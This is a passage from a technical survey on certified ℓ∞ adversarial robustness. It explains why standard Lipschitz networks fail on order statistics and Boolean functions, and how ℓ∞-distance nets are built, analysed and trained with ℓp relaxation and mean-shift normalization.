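The same budget applies to a network of any depth and width. For each hidden unit h, add up its changes over the d pairs formed by the all-zero vector and one of the other examples:

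S(h) = |h(e₁) − h(0)| + … + |h(e_d) − h(0)|,

where eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i. In the first layer S is at most 1, because the absolute weights sum to at most 1 and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any change. In the next layer, a unit with weights v₁, v₂, … over units h₁, h₂, … has a total of at most

|v₁| · S(h₁) + |v₂| · S(h₂) + … ≤ |v₁| + |v₂| + … ≤ 1.

The same bound holds at the final layer, so each of the two class scores has a total change of at most 1 over the d pairs. The changes in the two scores therefore add up to at most 2 over all pairs, and to at most 2/d for at least one pair. If both examples in that pair are classified correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d. One of the margins is then at most 1/d, which gives a certified radius of at most 1/(2d).

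The maximum exceeds this limit because it changes by 1 on each of the d pairs, for a total of d. The Lipschitz condition allows this total because it restricts each change separately, but a stack of bounded affine layers cannot reach it.

Zhang and colleagues prove the 1/(2d) limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND, majority and XOR. The proof uses pairs of inputs that differ in one entry and have different labels. The dataset in this proof is exponentially large for some functions, but a dataset of at most d + 1 examples is always enough to limit the radius to 1/d. Zhang and colleagues also construct a standard Lipschitz network that reaches 1/(2d), so the limit cannot be lowered.

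### Order statistics

The maximum is one of the order statistics, which also include the minimum and the median. On Boolean inputs, the k-th largest entry is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1. All order statistics are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but for d ≥ 2 standard Lipschitz networks can't approximate any of them well. Zhang and colleagues prove that somewhere in the cube [0, 1]^d the error is at least

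1/2 − 1/(2d).

For the maximum, this follows from the OR example. For some pair of inputs, the network's output changes by at most 1/d while the maximum changes by 1. The errors at the two inputs therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

| Number of inputs d | Best radius on OR using the maximum | Limit for a standard Lipschitz network | Minimum worst-case error for the maximum |
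|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.4994 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.4998 |

A network that ignores its input and always outputs 1/2 has a worst-case error of 1/2. With hundreds of inputs, even the best standard Lipschitz network barely improves on this. Every such network also has an error of at least 0.05 throughout some cube with sides of at least 0.1, so the failure is not confined to isolated points.

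### Why MaxMin networks need depth

GroupSort computes order statistics directly, so it can escape the limit, but MaxMin compares only two numbers at a time. The maximum of two affine units can change by as much as the two units' changes combined, so each MaxMin layer can double the budget in the proof above. A network with M affine layers has M − 1 MaxMin layers between them, which gives it a budget of 2^(M−1). Its worst-case error on any order statistic is at least

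1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d.

Each round of pairwise comparison halves the number of candidates for the maximum. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image require ten rounds, so the network needs at least 11 affine layers. Zhang and colleagues found no earlier work on MaxMin networks that used more than four layers, and with four layers the error is at least 0.495. A depth proportional to log d is enough for any order statistic, because a MaxMin network can carry out an efficient sorting procedure.

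Representing every Boolean function of d inputs requires depth proportional to d. Zhang and colleagues prove this by first showing that a MaxMin network that fits Boolean data can be replaced by one of the same size in which each row of the weight matrices has at most one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The new network is a logic circuit made of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates. A circuit with M layers and a single output has fewer than 2^(M+1) gates, but most Boolean functions of d inputs need at least on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow in proportion to d.

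This second result probably matters less for images, because most Boolean functions are essentially random tables of outputs, which a useful image classifier does not need to reproduce. The logarithmic depth required to compute a maximum matters more, and it already exceeds the depth of the networks that researchers trained.

Larger groups reduce the depth required, but sorting them takes more computation. Anil and colleagues found that sorting the whole layer was often harder to train than MaxMin. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian and Biau, 2020) also studies larger groups, but in the Euclidean norm. A two-layer ℓ∞-distance net can represent every order statistic and every Boolean function because each neuron takes a maximum over all its inputs. SortNet trains with full sorting by estimating the sorted sums instead of computing them.

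### Weighing the explanations

Loss of gradient norm cannot be the whole explanation. The activation |z| is 1-Lipschitz and preserves the size of the gradient because its slope is always 1 or −1. A standard Lipschitz network with this activation can represent |x| exactly, but it cannot approximate the maximum of two inputs with an error below 1/4, because the theorem on order statistics covers every 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each entry separately. Neumayer and colleagues had shown that a suitable activation is enough for functions of one variable, but they left higher dimensions open. Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that the result does not extend to two or more inputs.

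The formula for a maximum of two inputs shows what goes wrong:

max(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2.

The first layer can compute (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 with rows whose absolute sums are 1. Adding the first result to the absolute value of the second gives max(x₁, x₂), but this takes weights of (1, 1), whose absolute sum is 2. In ℓ2, the first layer can instead be a rotation that computes (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the last layer can use weights of (1/√2, 1/√2), which have an ℓ2 norm of 1. This is why MaxMin makes a network no more expressive than the absolute value does in ℓ2, as Anil and colleagues showed, but strictly more expressive in ℓ∞.

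Training difficulty is another possible cause, because projecting every weight row adds computation and moves the weights away from where the gradient step put them. Anil and colleagues used a simple projection algorithm that suits GPUs, so its running time is unlikely to explain a certified accuracy of 2%. The theorems also hold for every choice of weights, so a better optimiser could not remove the limits on what shallow networks can express. Optimisation matters more for deep MaxMin networks, which can represent order statistics but are hard to train.

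Bounded affine layers cannot perform logic, and this is the best-supported explanation because it holds for any activation and gives an exact limit. It is less clear how much of the MNIST result this explains. Zhang and colleagues write that the 2% certified accuracy matches their theory. But the budget argument also limits a four-layer MaxMin network to a radius of about 0.005 on the OR dataset with 784 inputs, and the GroupSort network reportedly certified 79% of MNIST images at 0.1, about 20 times that radius.

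The OR examples differ in a single input, while images of different digits differ in many pixels. If two classes differ in the same 100 pixels, with each changing from 0 to 1, the output of a unit that averages those pixels changes by 1, which can certify a radius of 1/2. Averaging fails when the evidence lies in a few pixels whose positions vary from image to image, such as a short stroke that may appear in any of several places. Real digits probably contain both kinds of evidence. The theorems establish a weakness of the architecture, but they are not enough to predict its accuracy on a particular set of images.

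### Bounding the whole network at once

The theorems limit how much robustness can be proved with a layerwise bound, but an ordinary ReLU network may be much more robust than that. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so any ReLU network can be scaled down until every layer satisfies the ℓ∞ constraint, without changing its predictions. The scaling changes neither the true robust radius nor the certified radius, which stays the same because the margin and the layerwise Lipschitz bound are divided by the same factor. If the layerwise bound is loose, the certified radius is therefore too small both before and after scaling.

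A tighter certificate can come from bounding several layers together. In a two-layer ReLU network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, each hidden unit is either on or off. Let s be a list of ones and zeros that records which units are on. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is then at most

max over s of ‖W₂ · diag(s) · W₁‖∞,

where diag(s) removes the units that are off and the norm is the largest absolute row sum. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the slope under each pattern is 1, −1 or 0, so the joint bound is 1, compared with 2 for the layerwise bound.

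The joint bound also overcomes the limit for OR with two inputs. When neither input is negative, their maximum is

ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/2).

The layerwise bound for this network is 3. None of the eight on/off patterns gives a gradient whose entries have absolute values summing to more than 1, so the joint bound is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. No standard Lipschitz network can achieve a certified radius above 1/4 on this task.

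Huster and colleagues approximated the joint bound with a method of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and found that it gave better certificates on MNIST than the layerwise bound. Along one line through the input space, the trained network's slope varied more than it could in any network with an equally small layerwise bound, so training had made use of the extra freedom that the joint bound allows.

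Joint bounds can still be loose, because they include combinations of active units that never occur. For example, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a slope of 1 everywhere, and its two units are never on together. The joint bound is 2 because it includes the case where both are on. Huster and colleagues note that the bound can become arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

The main difficulty is the amount of computation. With 500 hidden units there are 2^500 patterns to check, and *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the search with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns form a matrix. The matrix has an entry for every pair of units, so it grows with the square of the network's width. Tsuzuku and colleagues wrote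 that such formulations take prohibitively long to compute for all but small networks.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) list three further approaches that their impossibility results probably do not cover: another semidefinite bound, one based on sparse polynomial optimisation, and bounds on the local Lipschitz constant around each input. Certifying with any of them takes longer than a forward pass through a standard Lipschitz network. A local bound can rule out patterns that do not occur near a given image, but the verifier must recompute it for every image.

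Training adds to the computation because the bound changes whenever the weights do. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) introduced LipLT, a bound for the whole network that is provably tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and can be used during training. The method bounds the difference between the scores of each pair of classes, which takes a lot of computation for very deep networks or many classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, the 200 classes of TinyImageNet form 19,900, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet form 499,500.

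The 2026 survey by Luo and colleagues lists convex relaxations and relaxed integer programs among the main methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. The 2025 paper on ℓp constants describes the ℓ∞ constant as the one that usually matters for images, but it studies ReLU networks with random weights, and estimates for random weights cannot certify a trained classifier.

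## The ℓ∞-distance neuron and what it can represent

An ordinary neuron adds up weighted inputs, and a stack of such sums can express very little in ℓ∞ once the absolute weights in each row must sum to at most 1. Zhang and colleagues (2021) dropped the weighted sum and built a neuron from a distance instead. The ℓ∞-distance neuron has a weight vector w and a bias b, and for an input x it outputs

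u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b = max(|x₁ − w₁|, …, |x_d − w_d|) + b.

With w = (0.5, 0.5), b = 0 and x = (0.2, 0.9), the two differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The weight vector works as a template, and a small output means every entry of x is close to the matching entry of w. The absolute value and the maximum are nonlinear, so the neuron needs no activation function.

In an ℓ∞-distance net, each neuron computes the ℓ∞ distance from its layer's input to its own weight vector. The layer's outputs form the input vector for the next layer. The last layer has one neuron per class. Since a small distance indicates a good match, the 2021 paper uses the negatives of the final outputs as class scores.

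### Why the network is 1-Lipschitz

For any two inputs x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖x − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ + ‖x′ − w‖∞.

The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so u(x) − u(x′) is at most ‖x − x′‖∞. Swapping x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction, and therefore

|u(x) − u(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞.

In ℓ∞, the change in a layer's output is the largest change in any single neuron. Since each neuron is 1-Lipschitz, a layer of any width is too, and so is a stack of such layers. This holds for any w and b, so training needs no projection step and the certified radius is always half the margin.

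The triangle inequality holds for every norm, so a single ℓ2-distance neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. A layer of such neurons may not be, because the output vector can move farther than any single output does. If each of n outputs changes by t, the vector moves by t·√n in ℓ2 and by t·n in ℓ1. For example, if all the neurons in a layer of 5,120, the width that Zhang and colleagues used, have the same weights, moving the input directly away from those weights by 0.01 raises every output by 0.01. The output vector then moves by 0.72 in ℓ2, 51.2 in ℓ1, and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Trained neurons do not all share the same weights, but a proof has to cover the worst case, and each further layer can multiply the change again.

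AdderNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks similar but has no such guarantee. Its neurons compute ℓ1 distances because additions take less computation than multiplications. It also relies on batch normalisation, which changes the Lipschitz constant by rescaling each layer's outputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing the normalisation would not give AdderNet a guarantee, even against ℓ1 perturbations, because stacked ℓ1 distances are not 1-Lipschitz.

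### Copying, negating and taking a maximum

A distance neuron with one large weight can select a single input coordinate. Suppose every coordinate lies between −C and C. If the jth weight is −2C and the others are zero, the jth difference is |xⱼ + 2C|, which is at least C, while every other difference is at most C. The maximum is therefore xⱼ + 2C, and adding a bias of −2C leaves xⱼ. The table shows this for x = (0.3, −0.5, 0.8) with C = 1 and a bias of −2.

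| Operation | Weights | Differences | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy x₂ | (0, −2, 0) | 0.3, 1.5, 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Negate x₂ | (0, 2, 0) | 0.3, 2.5, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Maximum of x₁ and x₂ | (−2, −2, 0) | 2.3, 1.5, 0.8 | 0.3 |

If all the weights are −2C, the neuron outputs the maximum of its inputs, a function that no standard Lipschitz network can approximate well. Slightly changing one of these weights shifts the corresponding input before the comparison. Computing a minimum takes two layers, since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

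At almost every input, a single entry determines the output of each neuron in an ℓ∞-distance net, so the network's output is locally one pixel value, or its negative, plus a constant. The network can therefore only approximate the average of two pixels, by joining many such pieces, whereas a bounded affine neuron computes it exactly.

### Approximating any 1-Lipschitz function

Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that for any function g that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ on a bounded region, and any error ε > 0, some ℓ∞-distance net stays within ε of g throughout the region. The net needs at most d + 2 neurons per layer, where d is the input dimension.

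The classic proof for narrow ReLU networks adds together many small bumps, one for each point on a grid. Adding is not safe here, because the slopes of the bumps can add up too. The proof for ℓ∞-distance nets takes a maximum instead, which keeps the result 1-Lipschitz. For each grid point z, it defines a pyramid

g(z) − ‖x − z‖∞,

which touches g at z and falls with slope 1 as x moves away. Since g cannot fall any faster, no pyramid ever rises above g. With a grid spacing of ε/2, every x has a grid point z within ε/2. At that point g(z) is at least g(x) − ε/2, and the pyramid falls by at most another ε/2 on the way to x. The maximum of all the pyramids therefore lies between g(x) − ε and g(x).

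The network computes this maximum one pyramid at a time. In each layer, d neurons copy the input forward, one neuron builds up the current pyramid coordinate by coordinate, and one keeps the largest value so far. The layers are narrow, but the network needs a huge number of them. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and an error of 0.1, the grid has more than 20⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10¹⁰²⁰. The theorem shows that the architecture can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but it doesn't show that a network of practical size can approximate a useful one.

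### Boolean functions in two layers

For inputs that are all 0 or 1, two layers give an exact representation. Zhang and colleagues (2022) start with a neuron that computes a logical OR of some inputs and the negations of others. The weight is −1 for each input that enters the OR directly, 2 for each that enters negated and 1/2 for each unused input, and the bias is −1. An input that makes the OR true differs from its weight by 2, any other input in the OR differs by 1, and an unused input always differs by 1/2. The neuron adds the bias to the largest difference, so it outputs 1 if the OR is true and 0 if it is false.

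Any Boolean function that is true for at least one input is an OR of ANDs, and each AND is the negation of an OR. The first layer therefore needs one neuron for each AND, to compute the corresponding OR, and a single neuron in the second layer computes the OR of the negated outputs. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first hidden neuron has weights (2, −1) and computes "not x₁, or x₂". The second has weights (−1, 2) and computes "x₁, or not x₂". The output neuron has weights (2, 2), and all three biases are −1.

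| x₁, x₂ | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold at 1/2 gives every row a certified radius of 1/2, twice the limit for a standard Lipschitz network.

Order statistics work in much the same way, and for these the inputs can take any values in a bounded range. The second largest of three numbers, for example, is

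max(min(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₃), min(x₂, x₃)).

The first layer computes the negative of each minimum as a maximum of negated inputs, and the second layer negates these results and takes their maximum.

A two-layer network can need an enormous width. Computing the k-th largest of d inputs takes one hidden neuron for every set of k inputs, which is about 10²³⁴ neurons for the median of 784 pixels. Zhang and colleagues note that a deeper network can compute the median by sorting, using a number of neurons polynomial in d.

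### A network that certifies its whole training set

Neither theorem gives a practical network size for a given set of images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives one for r-separated datasets, in which any two examples with different labels are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance. The paper proves that for every such dataset of n examples, a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with n hidden neurons certifies every example at ε = r.

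The first layer stores the dataset. Hidden neuron i has the training example xᵢ as its weight vector and no bias, so its output is the distance from the input to xᵢ. In the second layer, the neuron for class j has weight C on the hidden neurons that store examples of class j, weight 0 on the rest, and a bias of −C. The constant C is four times the largest absolute entry in the dataset. The score for class j is then

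max(C − distance to the nearest example of class j, largest distance to an example of any other class) − C.

Any two training examples are at most C/2 apart. When the input is a training example, the first term is therefore at least C/2 and the second is at most C/2, so the maximum equals the first term. The score for class j is then the negative of the distance to the nearest example of that class. The network is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each input the label of the closest stored example. At a training example, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores below −2r, so the margin is more than 2r and the certified radius is more than r.

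Take x₁ = (0.1, 0.2) in class A and x₂ = (0.9, 0.3) in class B. The largest entry is 0.9, so C = 3.6. At x₁, the hidden neurons output 0 and 0.8.

- **Score for A**, with weights (3.6, 0): max(3.6, 0.8) − 3.6 = 0.
- **Score for B**, with weights (0, 3.6): max(0, 2.8) − 3.6 = −0.8.

The margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.4, which is half the distance between the points and therefore the largest possible. If an attacker moves x₁ by 0.3 to (0.4, 0.5), the scores become −0.3 and −0.5, so the prediction is still A.

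Huster and colleagues had already shown that a Lipschitz function built from distances to the nearest examples can certify this much. The new result is that an ℓ∞-distance net of moderate size computes such a function exactly at the training points. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the construction has about 154 million weights, which is similar to the about 121 million in the six-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained in both 2021 papers.

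*Boosting* also gives a construction with L layers, whose hidden layers each need at most ⌈n/(L − 1)⌉ + K + 2d neurons for K classes. For six layers on CIFAR-10, this bound is 16,154 neurons per layer, about three times the 5,120 in the trained network. A narrower network may be enough, but the theorem does not prove that the trained architecture can certify its whole training set.

### How far apart the classes are

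The construction is useful only if the classes in real datasets are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each training and test image, they used an exact search to find the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found and r, which is half the smallest distance within the training set. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

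| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | r | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

In every row, r exceeds ε. On CIFAR-10, r is 27/255, more than three times the larger of the usual perturbations. The ratio of r to ε is much smaller on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Yang and colleagues compared MNIST's separation only with ε = 0.1, which makes the dataset look easier than it is at ε = 0.3. They also set aside a few problem images, such as an SVHN photograph that appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can label both copies correctly.

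Given these distances, overlapping classes can't explain low certified accuracy on the training set. Trained ℓ∞-distance nets have much lower certified accuracy than the constructed one even on their training images, which suggests a problem with training.

### A three-point dataset that defeats IBP

*Boosting* contrasts its theorem with an impossibility result for interval bound propagation (IBP). *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has a different label from the outer two. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier is robust at every radius below 1. The paper proves that, for every ReLU network, IBP fails to certify robustness at one or more of these radii.

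A single ℓ∞-distance neuron, |x| − 1, solves the problem. It is −1 at the middle point and 1 at the outer points. Since it is 1-Lipschitz, its sign cannot change within a distance of 1 of any of these points.

A ReLU network can compute the same function, |x| − 1, in the form ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1, but IBP then gives looser bounds. For x between −a and a, each ReLU output lies between 0 and a. IBP treats the two outputs as independent and bounds their sum by 2a, although they are never both positive. The upper bound on the network's output is therefore 2a − 1 instead of the true a − 1, so IBP can certify the middle point only for a below 1/2.

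Other ReLU networks may do better, but IBP cannot certify any single one at every radius below 1. A network with the right sign throughout the allowed region around each point must have an output that crosses zero at exactly −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that when a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include zero, so IBP cannot prove the label there.

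*Boosting* describes this as a fundamental advantage of ℓ∞-distance nets over conventional networks certified with IBP. The result is narrower than that in several ways:

- **It concerns the proof method.** Mirman and colleagues also show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below half the separation, for any set of labelled points on a line. IBP is just unable to prove it.
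- **It depends on the activation.** The theorem covers ReLU and extends to monotone bounded activations, but not to the absolute value. A conventional network with that activation can compute |x| − 1 directly, and IBP bounds it exactly. In preliminary experiments, though, Mirman and colleagues found that non-monotone activations made networks no easier to train or certify.
- **It requires certification all the way up to half the separation.** At a fixed fraction α of that distance, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit only for networks with one hidden layer, which fail on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points with alternating labels. For α = 1/2, that means nine points.

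The last restriction matters most for images, because the usual ε is below r on all four datasets in the table. In 2020, Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with nearly exact IBP bounds. Their result, applied to a nearest-neighbour score, implies that for every ε strictly below r there is a ReLU network that IBP can certify on the whole dataset. That network might be impractically large, while the ℓ∞-distance net needs only one hidden neuron per example. The demonstrated advantage of the ℓ∞-distance net is therefore that it is small and explicitly constructed, and the impossibility theorem does not explain IBP's low accuracy at the usual ε.

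### From training images to new ones

A network that stores its training set may still be useless on new images. The nearest-neighbour net labels a new image correctly only if the closest stored image belongs to the right class. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 from every training image of a wrong class, but this does not limit how far it can be from the nearest training image of the right class. If that distance is 0.4, the prediction may well be wrong.

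Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a family of problems in which this failure is almost total. Each example has d − 1 entries that are 1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination of them. The last entry is tiny, and its sign reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading that sign, but an attacker can set the entry to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. For a training set of 50,000, they choose d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. Most never appear in the training data, and for these a learning algorithm can only guess. Averaged over all possible tables, any algorithm's robust accuracy is below 51%.

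Prach and Lampert state this result for ℓ2, but the attack changes a single entry, so it works equally well in ℓ∞. The result also shows that r-separation guarantees little about unseen examples. Any two examples with different labels are 2 apart in ℓ∞, so the nearest-neighbour net certifies every training example at any radius below 1. But a combination missing from the training set is exactly 2 away from every stored example, so the class scores tie, and the network does no better than chance on almost everything outside the training set.

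Photographs are less hostile than this, since similar images usually have the same label. Prach and Lampert also prove a positive result in ℓ∞ for inputs with entries between 0 and 1. If some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius δ, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2, provided it has at least

37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples. With that many, a new input almost always has a stored example within δ, while examples of other classes are at least 2δ away. For MNIST, taking δ = 0.369 gives about 4 × 10³⁷⁵ examples, and the dataset has 60,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and real digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so far fewer examples may be enough. The theorem gives no way to tell how many.

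Experiments also suggest that generalisation is a separate difficulty. Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks in ℓ2 could fit the training images robustly but were less robust on test images, and that more training data reliably helped. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy for three robust training methods, and narrowed the gaps for two of them by adding dropout, which switches off random units during training. Neither study tested ℓ∞-distance nets, so this evidence is indirect.

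### The generalisation bound

Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove a guarantee for ℓ∞-distance nets in particular. It covers two-class problems in which the label y is 1 or −1 and the network predicts the sign of a single score g(x). The training examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the test data, and the network must have a width W of at least d. With high probability, for every network of depth L and width W, every radius r and every δ between 0 and 1, the robust test error at radius r is at most

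(share of training examples with y·g(x) ≤ r + δ) + Õ(L·W² / (δ·√n)) + smaller terms,

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The first term is small if the network classifies most training examples with a large margin. The second measures how much a network of this size could overfit.

By the Lipschitz property, a score above r cannot change sign within distance r, so the robust error is at most the share of test examples with y·g(x) ≤ r. A standard result bounds that share by the corresponding share of training examples plus a measure of the network's complexity. The proof bounds this complexity by replacing every distance neuron with a small ReLU network and applying a known result for ReLU networks, which produces the factor W².

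For the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the bound is uninformative. The MNIST network has five layers of width 5,120 and 60,000 training examples. Even with δ = 1 and every hidden constant ignored, the second term is

5 · 5,120² / √60,000 ≈ 535,000.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a useful bound must be well below 1. For the CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives a bound of about 700,000. Reducing the MNIST bound to 1 would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ training examples. Setting δ = 1 is also generous. Two images are never more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so if they have different labels and are both classified correctly, a 1-Lipschitz score cannot exceed 1/2 in absolute value on both.

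Zhang and colleagues call the bound dimension-free, in contrast to earlier bounds for general Lipschitz functions, which shrink only as n^(−1/d). The input dimension d does not appear in the formula, but the bound still depends on it indirectly because the theorem requires W ≥ d. On MNIST, a two-layer network must therefore have a width of at least 784, and even at that width the second term is about 5,000. For the nearest-neighbour construction with n hidden neurons, this term is about 2n^1.5/δ, so the bound weakens as the training set grows.

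## Training with sparse gradients

There is an ℓ∞-distance net that can certify every training image in CIFAR-10, but gradient descent does not find it. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that training such a network directly usually gives poor results, mainly because each training image changes only a handful of weights. They instead start training with a smoother distance in place of ℓ∞, and use normalization, initialization and a weight penalty suited to distance neurons.

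### Why so few weights move

Suppose the largest absolute difference between x and w in the neuron ‖x − w‖∞ + b occurs only in entry j. A slight change to any other weight does not change the output, so the gradient with respect to w is 1 or −1 in position j and zero everywhere else. The gradient with respect to x also has a single nonzero entry, so backpropagation passes the signal from each neuron to just one neuron in the layer below.

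Each training image can change very few of the network's weights. The hinge loss used in training depends on two scores per image, the true class's score and the highest other score. From each of these two outputs, the gradient follows one path down through the network and reaches one weight per layer. In a six-layer network, an image can therefore change at most 12 of the roughly 121 million weights. An epoch, which is one pass through the 50,000 training images, can change at most 600,000 weights, or 0.5% of the total. This count ignores normalization, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch when they trained from random weights.

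Each update can also lower the output by at most the gap between the two largest differences. If these are 0.50 and 0.45, reducing the larger one by more than 0.05 has no further effect, because the other difference then sets the output. Meanwhile, most weights keep their random starting values.

### Raising p from 8 to infinity

The most important part of the recipe is ℓp-relaxation, which trains the network with the neuron

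u(x) = ‖x − w‖ₚ + b

and raises p during training. For finite p, the gradient with respect to weight j is

∂u/∂wⱼ = −sign(xⱼ − wⱼ) · (|xⱼ − wⱼ| / ‖x − w‖ₚ)^(p−1).

The gradient with respect to xⱼ has the same size and the opposite sign. Every entry with a nonzero difference now receives some gradient, but as p grows, the exponent p − 1 quickly shrinks the gradients for smaller differences. The table shows this for a neuron whose four differences are 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Table values marked ≈ 0 are positive but below 10⁻⁶.

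| p | Distance | Gradient size for 0.50 | for 0.45 | for 0.30 | for 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.743 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.524 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |
| 32 | 0.501 | 0.97 | 0.04 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.00003 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1,000, the gradient for the second entry is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Only entries nearly equal to the largest still receive a substantial gradient. An entry 0.1% below the largest receives 37% of the largest entry's gradient, and an entry 1% below receives 0.004%.

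A small p spreads the gradient widely, but it also makes the ℓp distance a poor approximation of the ℓ∞ distance used in the final network. With 5,120 inputs, the ℓ8 distance can be up to 2.9 times the ℓ∞ distance. At p = 1,000, the ℓp distance is at most 0.9% larger than the ℓ∞ distance, so the final switch to p = ∞ changes each neuron very little.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train for 800 epochs. They hold p at 8 for the first 100, raise it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and set it to infinity for the last 50. During the rise, p doubles about every 93 epochs. The MNIST schedule has the same shape but takes 400 epochs.

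The learning rate stays at 0.02 while p is 8, then decreases along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, as is usual, the rate has fallen to about 1% of its starting value when p becomes infinite. Training therefore changes the weights mostly while the network is smoothed, and makes only small corrections in the last phase, where the gradients are truly sparse.

The certificate applies to the final network, where p = ∞, so the smoothing does not affect it. But the relaxed network is not 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, and this interfered with the hinge loss.

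### Keeping the outputs centred

Conventional networks start with outputs that average zero, because random positive and negative weights cancel. A distance is never negative, so nothing cancels. If the input is all zeros and the d weights come from a standard normal distribution, the expected output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron without a bias is roughly

√(2 log d).

For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, this is about 4.0. Every input to the next layer is then near 4.0. That layer has 5,120 inputs per neuron and adds about 4.1. After five layers the outputs are around 20.

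There is probably another problem besides the size of these numbers. When every input to a neuron is near 20 and the weights lie between −4 and 4, all the differences x − w are positive. Taking their absolute value changes nothing, so the neuron just computes the maximum of xⱼ − wⱼ.

Batch normalization, the standard remedy in conventional networks, subtracts each unit's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The division would weaken the certificate. Two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the outputs of a first-layer distance neuron span a range of at most 1 and have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Dividing by it would multiply the neuron's Lipschitz constant by at least 2. Normalization in later layers could multiply the constant again, and computing the certificate would require dividing the margin by the product of these factors.

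Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the batch mean from each unit's output but don't divide by the standard deviation. This mean-shift normalization follows every hidden layer but not the output layer. At test time, a running average from training replaces the batch mean, so the network subtracts a fixed number from each unit's output. That number acts as a bias, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1 and the hidden layers don't need a separate bias.

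### Starting from layers that copy

Even with smoothed gradients and normalization, deeper ℓ∞-distance nets trained worse than shallow ones. A deeper net can compute the same function as a shallower one if its extra layers copy their inputs, so lower training accuracy suggests that the optimizer failed to find good weights. The remedy is to initialize layers to copy their inputs. Kaiming He and colleagues had addressed the same problem in conventional networks with ResNet, which adds a layer's input to its output.

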